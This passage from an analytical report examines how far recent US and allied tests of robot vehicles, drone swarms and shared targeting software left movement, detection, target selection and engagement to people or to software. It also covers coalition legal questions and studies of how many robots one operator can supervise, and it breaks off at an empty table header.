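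A technician at the test told the Army that soldiers could mount machine guns, drones and rockets on the same vehicles. Machine guns would complicate approval again because they fire many times at a target that may be moving. The operator would need to know whether an approval covered one burst, one target or everyone near it.

### Two robots sent uphill to look for drones

Anduril and Overland AI had worked together a year earlier, in September 2025, on a test of defence against drones. The only first-hand account is a news release from Anduril (2025), which sells the sensors and the drone it describes.

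The test began with a convoy of one crewed vehicle and two of Overland AI's ULTRA ground robots. The robots carried Anduril's sensors, radars and electronic warfare equipment to jam or otherwise disrupt drones' radio signals. An Anduril Ghost-X drone keeping watch nearby spotted "enemy" drones out of sight of the crewed vehicle, and the operator ordered both robots up nearby hills to get a better reading. They drove there without further human help. Their sensors began to track the incoming drones, and the network alerted the operators and gave them the information they needed to respond with electronic warfare.

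The division of tasks is clearer here than at Fort Knox, because Anduril states that the operator tasked both robots. The drone's detection changed the plan only after a person had acted on it. In the Marines' 2015 UTACC test, the ground robot's software launched its drone without an order when the robot could not find what it was searching for. The newer vehicles drove over much harder ground than the university floor used in 2015, but a person kept the decision to task the drone, which software had made ten years earlier.

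Anduril is vaguer about the response. Its release describes operators receiving an alert, which implies that a person decided whether to jam the drones. It also says that every step, including the response, went through one shared interface "without manual coordination or data transfers". That could mean only that nobody had to read coordinates over a radio or type them into a second screen, or it could mean that the software prepared the jamming and a person merely confirmed it. The release doesn't establish whether any jamming took place or worked.

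It is also unclear whether the Ghost-X "spotted" the drones through software that recognised them in the video or through a person watching the screen. The warning reaches the network either way, so the difference matters little for selling a connected system. But it matters a good deal for working out what the machines did, because the whole sequence depended on that first sighting.

### When a sensor commands a weapon

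Drone defence leaves less time for human approval than an attack on a parked vehicle does. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. In that time, someone has to detect it, make sure it isn't friendly, choose a weapon and fire. If four drones arrive together, an operator who handles them one at a time has about 12 seconds for each.

In April 2026, the 1st Cavalry Division tested Golden Shield, a system that shortens this process by linking the machines directly, at Fort Hood, Texas. According to the U.S. Army's *1st Cavalry Division tests 'Golden Shield' counter-drone system*, an autonomous sensor on one vehicle detected and classified a hostile drone, then sent data and "an engagement command" to an autonomous weapon on another vehicle. The weapon was then to destroy the drone. The Army presents this as the first live demonstration of that sequence and says the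 system reduces the mental load on soldiers.

That description includes no person between the detection and the command, though it may leave out an approval that everyone involved took for granted. Taken literally, it means that software detected the target, divided the tasks and gave the order to engage, because the sensor both found the target and passed it to another vehicle's weapon. Golden Shield wasn't a mixed team like the one that searched at Fort Knox, but it is a useful comparison because turning one machine's detection into another machine's order to fire would also work in such a team.

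The Army's Project Sandhills 2.0 also used a defensive gun of this sort, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026, and there the Army did mention a person. The project was mainly about breaching, which means opening a lane through mines, wire or ditches for other vehicles. Roaten explains in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* that the engineers added drone defence because small drones flown by video link, which are common in Ukraine, could wreck a breaching operation by hitting the vehicles that clear the way.

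In *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, Allums (2026) reports for the Army that a truck with anti-drone equipment "locked onto and shot down drones within seconds". According to a photo caption, the Edda turret, mounted on a Ford F-250 pickup, combined acoustic and visual tracking with a "human-authorized effector" (whatever acts on the target, such as a gun, missile or jammer). Military Times took the phrase as a sign that people remained part of critical decisions.

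That is a lot to rest on a caption, because "human-authorized" could describe at least three arrangements:

- A soldier looks at each drone and approves each shot.
- A soldier approves a drone as a target, and the turret chooses when to fire and how often.
- A soldier switches the turret on for ten minutes, and it fires at any drone that comes within range.

All three arrangements involve human authorisation. In the first, a soldier authorises every shot, while in the third the soldier only switches the turret on and can at most stop it after that. A shot "within seconds" is possible in all three, although this gets harder in the first as more drones arrive. Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, called the anti-drone systems autonomous, which fits the third arrangement best but doesn't rule out the others. He was explaining the equipment's benefits, and probably wasn't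 choosing his words to distinguish between the three.

### Breaching along routes that soldiers drew

According to the Army's more specific account of the breaching, soldiers built digital routes and sent the trucks along them to carry out the breach. Allums calls the trucks autonomous and Drummey calls them semi-autonomous. Both descriptions are fair, because the trucks drove themselves but soldiers had decided where the lane would be and when each truck would go.

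On another lane, a vehicle fired a line charge, a tube or rope of explosive that a rocket pulls across an obstacle before it detonates. In a separate test on 21 August, a Black Widow drone filmed the explosion of another charge, filled with explosive slurry. Allums doesn't identify who set off either charge. A line charge isn't aimed at a person, and soldiers had picked the obstacle in advance, so a machine that fired one on arrival would be making a smaller decision than one that selected an enemy. But the explosion would kill anyone standing in the lane. Somebody had to confirm that the lane was clear, and the Army's account leaves out whether a soldier did this through a camera, by standing at a distance with a trigger, or only when planning the route.

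Soldiers had much the same role in movement at Fort Hood, where the 36th Engineer Brigade used RACER's heavy vehicle in a breaching demonstration in October 2025, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* describes training in which James Chubb, a combat engineer from that brigade, operated several autonomous vehicles, including a RACER vehicle and an ULTRA that could lay a smokescreen while driving towards its objective. The vehicles navigated "primarily" by routing themselves to a GPS location, so operators may have driven them manually some of the time. That would be sensible near a minefield, where a vehicle a metre outside its lane may be lost.

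The question of who drives also applies to the 101st Airborne Division's robotic breach in Louisiana in April 2026. If soldiers steered the vehicles by remote control, the breach kept people away from the explosives, which is the main purpose of a breaching robot, but handed none of the five functions to software. In that case, the event could be an engineering success and still provide no evidence about delegated decisions.

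### Eighteen drones from one launcher

Most of these tests used a small amount of force against a mock target, a drone or an obstacle. A demonstration at Grafenwöhr, a training area in Germany, used more at once. Portal Obronny's *Wyrzutnia roju dronów na bezzałogowej platormie. U.S. Army zaprezentowała R3NEGADE* reports that on 12 November the US Army and its research and development command showed two R3NEGADE ground robots there. Eighteen drones took off one after another from a launcher on the first robot. The Polish outlet says the drones carried out an autonomous "kamikaze" attack with explosives, in which each drone destroys itself on impact.

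People remotely operated the second robot's launchers for Javelin anti-tank missiles. Other drones laid a smokescreen, and a larger one carried an anti-armour weapon. Soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade steered each of the robot's small attack drones by video link. This was an older way of attacking than that of the other vehicle's eighteen drones, which attacked by themselves.

"Autonomous" could mean two things here, depending on how the eighteen drones found the target. A soldier may have entered its coordinates before launch, so that the soldier selected the target and the drones only flew to it. Artillery crews have aimed shells in much the same way for a century, though shells can't change course. Or the drones may have carried a description of the target, such as a type of vehicle, and searched for a match. Software would then have detected and selected the target as well as flying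 the drones to it. Portal Obronny mentions only one target, which makes coordinates slightly more likely, because several targets would have better tested whether the drones could choose.

Even with fixed coordinates, eighteen drones need some way to divide the work. If the third drone destroys the target, the fifteen behind it can hit the wreck, look for another target, circle or fly home. Engineers may have programmed that choice in advance, a soldier may have made it during the attack, or the drones may have made it among themselves. The report doesn't cover this or whether anyone approved the strike. If someone did, a single approval may have released all eighteen warheads, whereas the soldiers flying drones from the other vehicle had to guide each attack.

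### Where people kept the decision

The table shows who or what performed each of the five functions at each event. "Not disclosed" means that the accounts above don't establish whether a person or a machine performed the function.

| Event | Movement | Detection | Division of tasks | Target selection | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril and Overland AI, September 2025 | Software drove the ground robots | Sensors tracked the drones; first sighting not disclosed | Operator sent both robots uphill | Not disclosed | Operators alerted to respond; final step not disclosed |
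| Golden Shield, April 2026 | Not disclosed | Software | Software passed the target to another vehicle | Not disclosed | "Autonomous" weapon; human approval not disclosed |
| Sandhills 2.0 breaching trucks, August 2026 | Software, on routes that soldiers built | Not disclosed | Soldiers dispatched the trucks | Soldiers chose the lane | Who fired the line charge not disclosed |
| Sandhills 2.0 anti-drone turret, August 2026 | "Semi-autonomous" truck | Software tracked by sound and sight | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Human-authorized"; per shot or in advance not disclosed |
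| Fort Knox, October 2026 | Software, in a corridor that the operator marked | Software | Operator assigned the mission; roles not disclosed | Operator, from cropped images | Person approved the simulated shot |
| Grafenwöhr, drone swarm | Drones flew themselves; ground robot not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Autonomous" attack; human approval not disclosed |
| Grafenwöhr, second vehicle | Soldiers flew the attack drones; ground robot not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Soldiers controlled the launchers and attack drones remotely |

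Driving the ground vehicles was the task that the organisers most clearly handed to machines. Where they describe it, a person set a destination, a route or a corridor, and software drove. People also decided whether to send vehicles out in the Anduril test, at Sandhills and at Fort Knox, although it's uncertain how much they directed the Fort Knox vehicles after that.

The evidence for human control over force is narrower than the organisers' general statements suggest. Fort Knox is the only event for which a named official describes approval before each shot, and the shots were simulated. The phrase about the Sandhills turret is evidence of some human authorisation, but doesn't show when it happened. The soldiers who flew attack drones at Grafenwöhr clearly controlled them, but by teleoperation. The public descriptions of the eighteen drones and Golden Shield use the word "autonomous" without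 further detail.

The accounts leave out the most about target selection, and these omissions matter more than those about movement because software may have discarded possible targets before anyone saw them. The Fort Knox accounts again come closest to an answer, since the operator there received an image of each detection. But the accounts don't give the software's threshold or the number of objects it did not flag.

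It is a reasonable guess that the Army delegates more when the target is a drone than when it might be a person, but there are too few events, with too many details missing, to confirm it. A drone leaves less time for approval, and shooting one down by mistake usually means a financial loss rather than a death. Golden Shield fits this pattern, and the turret might too. The swarm at Grafenwöhr doesn't, because it attacked a target with explosives in what the Army presented as support for soldiers making longer-range strikes.

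### Who had something to sell

Anduril wrote the account of its own test. It concluded that "the network held, the handoffs worked", but gave no number of runs, detection range or response time. Its main audience, the Army, is also a major customer. According to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, the Army combined 120 of its purchases from the company into a ten-year contract that could be worth up to $20 billion.

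Overland AI's awards are smaller but depend more directly on self-driving vehicles. John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, reports that in August 2025, the month before the test with Anduril, the Army awarded Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI agreements worth about $15.5 million in total. Each company was to fit its driving software to the Army's Infantry Support Vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. The Marine Corps then awarded Overland AI a $20 million contract for its ground vehicles, which Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, describes as the first of its kind. Forterra also had an interest in Sandhills, where, according to Roaten, the Army tested a Ford F-250 running the company's AutoDrive software. More orders may follow, since Military Times reports that in July 2026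 the Army picked four companies to build prototypes for autonomous breaching.

These interests affect which facts get published, though they don't make the accounts false. A company that wants to sell driving software benefits from the claim that its vehicles moved without help, and the military customer benefits from the assurance that a person controls the weapon. Both claims appear prominently in the publicity for Fort Knox and Sandhills. Neither party benefits from publicizing failed runs or slow approvals. OKDiario points out that nobody has published hits, misses or response times for Fort Knox, and that the main text of the Army's article mentions three companies without naming them.

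The Army and DARPA were describing their own projects, though they don't sell vehicles. DARPA had written in January 2026 that RACER was approaching its conclusion, so by October it had reason to interest the commands that might take over the technology. DARPA has planned another test for December 2026 to collect the opinions of soldiers, whom Gregory called the best evaluators because they are honest. Soldiers who had operated the vehicles could report how long they had to judge each image and whether they or the software sent the covering vehicles forward.

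## What changes when several countries' robots work as one team?

In the American tests, the robots, the operators and the chain of command all belonged to one country's armed forces. In a multinational team, a British drone might use detection software that Australian engineers trained to find a truck, then send the truck's position to an American operator with a rocket launcher. The American has to judge a report from an unfamiliar sensor, and may have different rules from the British on when to fire.

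Many multinational exercises avoid this problem. *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise* (Aliotta, 2022) describes one in Germany in which American soldiers played the enemy and used ground robots against American and allied troops. In one raid, smoke from the robots grounded Apache helicopters until it cleared. Troops from more than ten countries took part, but all the robots Aliotta describes were American.

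Allies who combine their robots can share a map, sensor data, control of the robots or the trained models that recognise targets. A shared map leaves each country in charge of its own robots, but with shared control or models, an operator depends on choices that another country's engineers made, often without knowing what those choices were.

### One control station for five countries

At Autonomous Warrior 2018, held that November at Jervis Bay, Australia, five allies tried to share control of air, ground and sea vehicles. Scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States connected the vehicles to a common control station called Allied IMPACT, or AIM. According to the UK Government's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems military*, they did this because existing systems tended to need their own type of control station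 and at least one operator each.

Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, report that 14 organisations supplied AIM's 22 components. One operator used AIM to manage 17 vehicles, six of them real and the rest presumably simulated. The operator could order plays, as OFFSET's commanders did. One program recommended places to search, using intelligence reports and its own simulations of how an intruder would behave. An animated on-screen figure briefed the operator and, on request, explained a recommendation or gave the source of information. These answers are especially useful in a coalition, where an operator may not know which country's sensor produced a report or how reliable that sensor is.

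In six live trials, an experienced operator ran the station during simulated smuggling, an attack on a base and the protection of a military unit. Seven military experts from four of the countries watched and rated the system. The experts took the controls in seven simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks.

Mission completeness averaged above 92%. Operators took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a commander's question, and more than 95% of their answers were correct. These figures probably come from the simulated trials, where the team collected its performance data. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers a kilometre in 100 seconds, so that response might be fast enough for a patrol but too slow to defend a harbour. Pongracic and colleagues don't say what counted as a response.

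Operators coped partly by dropping less important tasks. Six of the seven experts saw "great value" in the concept, but their trust in the system varied, which the team attributed to the system's immaturity or the experts' limited understanding of it. The team listed the accuracy of weapon engagements among its measures but left it out of the results, so the trial is better evidence about managing a mixed fleet than about using force with one. The trial also didn't compare how operators treated their own country's vehicles with how they treated an ally's.

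### A common robot, and words that differ

The European Union started with the vehicles in its Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (iMUGS) project, which began in 2020. The project cost €32.6 million, and the EU paid about 93% of it. Thirteen companies and institutes from seven countries fitted their sensors, radios and software to THeMIS, a tracked robot made by Milrem Robotics of Estonia.

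Accounts differ on how many demonstrations there were. The European Commission's *EDIDP* (2022) lists one at Versailles as the fifth, after events in Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Belgium. Stronell, in *EU's iMUGS programme conducts final technology demonstration*, calls one near Berlin on 15 December 2022 the fifth and last. The Spanish company GMV then led another "final" demonstration near Madrid on 26 April 2023, bringing the total to seven.

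The first demonstration, in Estonia, most clearly paired a ground robot with drones. According to Army Technology's *Milrem Robotics-led iMUGS consortium showcases manned-unmanned teaming*, THeMIS worked with a tethered drone and a free-flying one. In Belgium, three THeMIS robots worked with ten smaller ground robots. The Belgian Royal Military Academy's *The iMUGS Consortium demonstrates swarming missions with multiple robotic systems* describes five of these mapping the terrain for a shared picture of the battlefield and five carrying supplies. Near Berlin, THeMIS robots scouted as a swarm and sent their sensor data to a command centre before German soldiers attacked a mock enemy in a village. At Versailles, the partners showed swarming only on video, in a simulator.

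The iMUGS partners mainly shared sensor data and a map. The Commission, the academy and Stronell list the tasks the robots completed, but give no failure rates, timings or numbers of operators. In these accounts, the soldiers always came from the host country, whether Belgium, France or Germany. The project combined several countries' industries, but there is no sign that two countries' soldiers ever commanded the same robots. A successor, iMUGS2, started in November 2025 with 29 partners. Kemp (2026), in *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028*, reports that it will end with an exercise in Norway.

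Combining vehicles from different manufacturers has been harder. In February 2026, the European Defence Agency (EDA), which coordinates military cooperation among EU members, tested armed ground robots on a snow-covered range in Norway with participants from nine countries. *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, from FFI, the Norwegian institute that ran the ten-day trial, describes several problems. Some vehicles were incompatible with the control system, so engineers had to build software "bridges" between them. Interference disrupted the radio links during preparations, although nobody was jamming them. David Kolden, who coordinated the trial, said that the partners interpreted words and concepts very differently, and that misunderstandings continued even after long discussions.

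Kolden doesn't name the disputed words, but a disagreement over "identified", for example, would matter. Suppose one army calls a target "identified" when software has labelled it, while another uses the word only after a person has checked the image. Even if both armies used the same message format, a gunner in the second army could then receive an "identified" target that nobody had looked at.

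The European Defence Agency (EDA) has also tested ground robots and drones together for logistics, where a misunderstanding is less dangerous. The EDA's *First EU-level OPEX campaign tests UAV and UGV systems in Italy* (2025) describes a campaign near Rome that began with single machines and moved on to simulated supply missions using both types. Its *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* (2025) reports that eight drones and ten ground robots completed 333 missions in 280 hours of testing, or about 50 minutes each. The agency's summary doesn't include a success rate.

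Two more campaigns were due in autumn 2026. In Portugal, ground robots and drones were to carry supplies to the front together, and in a separate scenario explosive drones were to attack several targets at night, according to The Brussels Times' *EU trials cutting-edge defence tech in live-fire, multi-domain scenarios in Portugal*. Euronews' *Au Portugal, l'Europe teste ses innovations militaires* (2026) confirms that the wider Portuguese exercise took place and lasted three weeks. In Switzerland, mixed teams were to deliver goods and evacuate the wounded in an urban area from 16 to 20 November, according to the European Defence Agency's *Switzerland to host EU OPEX campaign* (2026). Portal Obronny's *Polskie roboty na manewrach ALPEX 2026* gives the Swiss campaign's most important aim as finding out whether a Polish robot can work with another country's soldiers and command systems, which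 the iMUGS demonstrations had left largely untested.

### Sharing the software that finds targets

Australia, Britain and the United States have shared detection models under AUKUS, their defence partnership. A detection model is a trained program that finds objects in camera images and gives each one a label and a score.

The first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial took place at Upavon, an airfield in southern England, in April 2023. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UK Hosts Inaugural AUKUS AI & Autonomy Trial* (2023) reports that engineers from the three countries developed models together and flew them on drones from different countries, including the British Ghost and the Australian CT220. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) adds that they retrained models while the drones were flying. According to Forces News, the purpose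 was to improve performance against known targets and to recognise new ones.

The role of the ground vehicles is less clear. Janes lists a Viking ground robot alongside a British tank, an old Eastern Bloc troop carrier and other armoured vehicles. The troop carrier was almost certainly a target, but the Viking may have searched with the drones or served as another target. The UK Government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) describes the countries' machines as a "collaborative swarm", which makes it more likely that the Viking searched. The partners promoted the trial as a series of world firsts without giving detection or false-alarm rates.

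The next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment), focused on ground robots and took place in South Australia in late 2023. British and American vehicles stood in for autonomous rocket launchers and other ground robots. Their missions included long-range strikes, although they carried no weapons. Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare and lasers and targeted their navigation, to test whether they could finish their missions and stay connected. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) calls the trial successful but doesn't give how many missions succeeded or how many links failed. The partners shared sensitive knowledge in this trial, because a country that runs such a test learns how to stop its allies' robots.

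Later AUKUS trials added simulated attacks and larger groups. One took place at an American-led exercise in February and March 2024, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. Drones from all three countries flew together, and a joint team retrained their software and loaded it onto them. In July 2025, at Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia, the partners used autonomous air, land and sea platforms against a mock amphibious landing. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* mentions reconnaissance and simulated strikes directed by a military headquarters, but does not specify which platforms performed each task.

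Another trial, on Salisbury Plain in England in March 2026, used only drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that operators launched up to six at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones divided an area among themselves, scanned it and sent images to the operator. A shared command hub let the three countries exchange mission and sensor data almost immediately.

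### When the tested model is no longer the one in use

Engineers test a detection model on images whose contents they already know, and count the objects it finds, misses and mislabels. The result applies only to that version of the model. Retraining changes the numbers the model uses to compute its answers, so teaching it to recognise one new object can change how it scores all the others.

In a hypothetical case, a model mislabels 2% of tractors as armoured vehicles when engineers test it. During a mission, the team retrains it with 40 pictures of a new rocket launcher half hidden under trees. The new version finds the launcher but mislabels 10% of tractors. The label on the operator's screen looks the same as before, so the operator has no reason to trust it less.

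Exchanging a model with an ally creates a different problem, because the same model then has to work on different images. If an Australian drone flew twice as high as the British drone used in the tests, with an identical camera, a truck would fill only a quarter as many pixels. The British test result would then be a poor guide to how well the model worked on the Australian drone.

The feedback used for retraining can also be misleading. On Salisbury Plain, the models improved through "identification and confirmation cycles". The Australian account doesn't explain these, but they probably involved people checking the software's detections, with the answers then used for training. Such checks can reduce false alarms but do much less to reduce missed targets, which the operator at Fort Knox had no obvious way to notice either. If an operator wrongly confirms a tractor as an armoured vehicle,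 the next version is trained on that mistake, and an exchange of models could then spread it to two other countries' drones.

A quick retest would catch some of these errors. Engineers could keep a fixed set of images, run each new version of the model on them and reject any version that performed worse than the last. This takes many images, though. If a model makes no mistakes on n images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the model mislabels fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles, a team would need to test it on about 300 pictures of them, taken in conditions similar to the mission's, without a single mistake. The team might have only a dozen pictures of the new target. The retest could therefore show that the model still recognised the old objects, but not how reliably it recognised the new one.

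AUKUS has given partial answers. The teams at Upavon tested and evaluated their joint models, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's defence research agency, said common standards allowed the partners to exchange retrained models rapidly in 2026. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026), in an account of uncrewed vessels, lists a shared test and reference environment among the year's plans. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires new testing if machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon operates. It's less clear whether that requirement would cover a model on an unarmed drone that reports targets to another country's launcher.

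The trial announcements don't specify what test a retrained model has to pass, who can approve its use or whether operators learn that the version has changed. The testing requirement is clearer for the drones and robots themselves, at least in Europe. The European Defence Agency's *EDA tests autonomous systems ahead of operational experimentation campaign* describes acceptance tests that every drone and ground robot had to pass before the Italian campaign. A model retrained in flight would need a similar check that takes only minutes. The team would also have to make sure every drone received the update, or two of them might label the same truck differently.

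### Taking control of an ally's robot

NATO's standard for drone control, STANAG 4586, sets out five levels at which a country can share its drone with an ally. At level 1 the ally receives the drone's data through the owner, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. At level 3 the ally also controls the drone's camera or other equipment. Level 4 adds control of its flight, and level 5 adds launch and landing. An ally that controls only the camera can decide where to look for targets, while the owner still decides where the drone goes.

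The clearest examples AUKUS has published come from the sea. In October 2024, operators in the United States remotely controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. At Talisman Sabre in July 2025, Australia handed control of a large underwater vehicle based in Britain back to the British, according to GovConExec's *AUKUS Partners, Japan Test Underwater Communication at Talisman Sabre*. These events show that control can be handed over across very long distances, but the public accounts don't give how long the handovers took or how many attempts failed.

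Besides a working link, a handover requires both stations to agree on who is in command, or the vehicle may receive conflicting orders or none. The new operator also needs to know the vehicle's current task and settings, including what it will do if the link fails. If the British programmed a ground robot to drive home when the link fails, but an Australian operator expects it to stop, it could drive through a village the operator meant it to avoid. With an armed robot, the partners would also have to decide whether permission to fire passes to the new operator along with the steering.

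### Whose rules apply to a shared target?

In the example of the British drone, the Australian software and the American launcher, the American operator would normally follow American rules on when to fire. Under international law, each state is responsible for what its own forces do. It can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state break the law, so Britain's responsibility doesn't necessarily end when its drone sends the target's position.

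The allies' legal obligations also differ. Britain and Australia, for instance, have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. The shared hub could therefore send a target found by a British drone to an American launcher loaded with a weapon that British forces are banned from using. The British operator might not know what the launcher was carrying, or even that the hub had sent it the target.

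Legal review before the mission is just as divided. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's members, including Britain and Australia, to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. American lawyers might review the launcher, while Britain might treat its drone as a surveillance aircraft and Australia might treat its detection model as software. Even if each decision were reasonable, nobody would have reviewed the combination of drone, model and launcher that attacked the truck.

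In some air campaigns, coalitions have dealt with conflicting national rules by giving each country an officer, known as a red card holder, who could keep its aircraft out of a strike that broke its rules. This veto is harder to use when a country's contribution is one detection that reached a shared hub a few seconds earlier. The partners could attach restrictions to the data, so that British detections, for example, went only to weapons that Britain allowed, but they would have to write those restrictions before the mission.

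The partners' public answers are general. In *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, the UK Government promises "context-appropriate meaningful human control" and describes drones that let a human operator find and destroy targets on the ground. It doesn't specify which country the operator would come from or who judges what is appropriate. The Australian Department of Defence refers to the partners' "respective" legal obligations, which implies that each country follows its own, but the statement comes after a passage on hypersonic weapons and may cover only those. The European Defence Agency (2025) has acknowledged a lack of common regulations and safety procedures, mainly in connection with uncrewed vessels.

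Allies often keep their legal arrangements confidential, so the partners may have agreed on more than they have published. Whatever they agreed, they would still need a record of what happened in each attack. AIM could already do some of this in 2018, by showing the source of a piece of information and logging a mission for review. The record for a shared target would also need to include the version of the detection model, the country that last retrained it, the image, and the name of the person who checked that image, if anyone did.

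## How many robots can one person supervise?

The person who checks a detection before an attack may also be supervising a dozen other vehicles. The time they have to study the image depends on how often those vehicles need help and for how long. Engineers combine these two quantities in a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct before some sit idle waiting for attention.

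### Nine vehicles and no spare time

Taranta and colleagues, who built Northrop Grumman's OFFSET system, credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003). Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to set it working again. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to serve NT/IT others. Adding the first robot gives the formula:

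fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of attention after every 10 minutes alone. In those 10 minutes the operator can attend to 20 other drones, so the fan-out is 21. A ground robot that needs one minute after every two minutes alone has a fan-out of only 3.

The formula assumes identical robots, but it is easy to adapt to a mixed team. Each vehicle takes IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, which is one divided by its fan-out. A drone takes 1/21 and a ground robot takes 1/3. Two ground robots therefore take two-thirds of the operator's time, leaving a third, or 7/21, which is enough for seven drones.

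Supervising these two ground robots and seven drones takes all of one operator's time. The operator follows a fixed schedule, alternating between a minute on a ground robot and 30 seconds on a drone, and returns to each ground robot every three minutes and each drone every ten and a half. Replacing one ground robot would free enough time for seven more drones.

The result also depends on how closely the operator is expected to watch the robots. If the operator has to check each drone every two minutes instead of every ten, the drone's fan-out drops from 21 to 5. An army can therefore assign more robots to each person by accepting less supervision, even if the robots haven't improved.

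### Queues, switching and emergencies

Real vehicles need help at irregular times. If an operator supervises three of these ground robots, the most the formula allows, and the times vary randomly around the same averages of two minutes alone and one minute of help, a robot that needs attention waits an average of 48 seconds for it. This result comes from a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times. In the model, the operator is still idle 21% of the time, because requests for help sometimes overlap, leaving other periods with none. Each robot works alone 53% of the time, compared with 67% on the exact timetable.

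The operator also needs time to work out what a vehicle was doing before they can help it. If this takes 15 seconds at each switch, a drone needs 45 seconds of attention and a ground robot needs 75. An operator with two ground robots then has time for only three drones instead of seven.

Emergencies are worse because they often affect many vehicles at once. If a gust of wind left all nine vehicles in the example needing help, the operator would take five and a half minutes to help them all, and a drone last in the queue would wait five minutes. Something similar happened at Fort Campbell on 17 November 2021, during the last OFFSET exercise. Adams and colleagues report that drones of one older model began falling out of the sky almost as soon as they launched, most likely because of the wind. The commander tried to recall the rest of that model, but first had to restore the position reports,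 which had stopped reaching the map.

Fan-out also treats neglect time as a fixed property of the robot. When many vehicles were launched together in the OFFSET exercises, many of them usually blocked one another, so each vehicle probably needed help sooner than it would have in a small group.

Group orders let one operator supervise more robots. If one play sends five drones to survey a building for 10 minutes, and ordering it takes 30 seconds, the operator can keep 21 plays running with 105 drones. The Raytheon BBN team aimed to put a hundred vehicles under one person in roughly this way with its CCAST system. But if one drone in each group also needs a minute of individual attention during the survey, the interaction time per play rises to 90 seconds, and the operator can manage only seven plays, or 35 drones.

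Published answers range widely. *Should we get involved?* cites a simulation of drone surveillance in which one operator could effectively control up to three robots. Taranta's group, whose own exercise put 174 vehicles under one user, cites an earlier project in which two people controlled fifty drones. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, argue that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number would be impractical.

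### Two commanders at Fort Campbell

Adams and her colleagues measured workload, the demand a task places on a person's thinking, sight, hearing, speech and movement, to find out whether one person can supervise 100 robots of different types. Their answer was yes. They believe theirs is the first workload data set from one person deploying physical robots on a complex mission in a real urban setting.

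The only participants were the CCAST team's two swarm commanders. Both had helped to develop the system since 2017, could repair it, and used its virtual-reality interface for three to eight hours a week. On 17 November, one commander noticed that the map was not displaying a new play and fixed the fault during the mission. Later in the same shift, the commander changed a communication port to restore the vehicles' position reports. A soldier who had only learned to operate the interface probably could not have made either repair.

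The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table measured noise. Software used these signals to estimate the demands on thinking, hearing, speech and movement. The researchers added a value for vision and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. The software produced a new estimate every five seconds.

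Over twelve shifts the team obtained 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours. Of these, 377 indicated overload, which amounts to about 31 minutes. The paper gives this share as 3.2%, although 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1%. The researchers seem to have divided by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range instead of the total, but the difference is too small to matter.

### Why 3% can still be "frequently"

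The researchers also write in their abstract that the commanders' estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". This is consistent with the 3%, because a commander's estimate can cross the threshold many times and stay above it for only a few seconds each time. The estimates reached overload in eight of the twelve shifts, and on the busiest day they crossed the threshold repeatedly.

That day was 16 November, when a large group of official visitors watched the first 35 minutes. The team wanted to launch every working vehicle immediately and keep as many as possible moving. Commanders normally gave blocked vehicles time to free themselves, but with visitors present, this commander started giving them new orders early. During the visit, 70 of 432 estimates (16%) were in overload. The commander had rated their own stress at 7 out of 7 about 15 minutes before the start.

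The longest unbroken overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the exercise's mock hazards had disabled and how many drones needed batteries. The longest overload of the whole study came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was creating orders that the system did not carry out. The team was using only 30 vehicles at that point, all of them simulated.

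An average over 17 hours doesn't show this clustering. The commanders were most overloaded when something had gone wrong or when they had to start many things at once, which are also times when a person may have to make important decisions quickly.

### How many of the robots were real?

The paper's appendix lists the vehicles the team planned to use in each shift, according to the briefing beforehand. Some were physical and others were simulated. The table shows these numbers next to the overload estimates. "Then" means the team changed the fleet during the shift.

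| Shift, November 2021 | Commander | Physical vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
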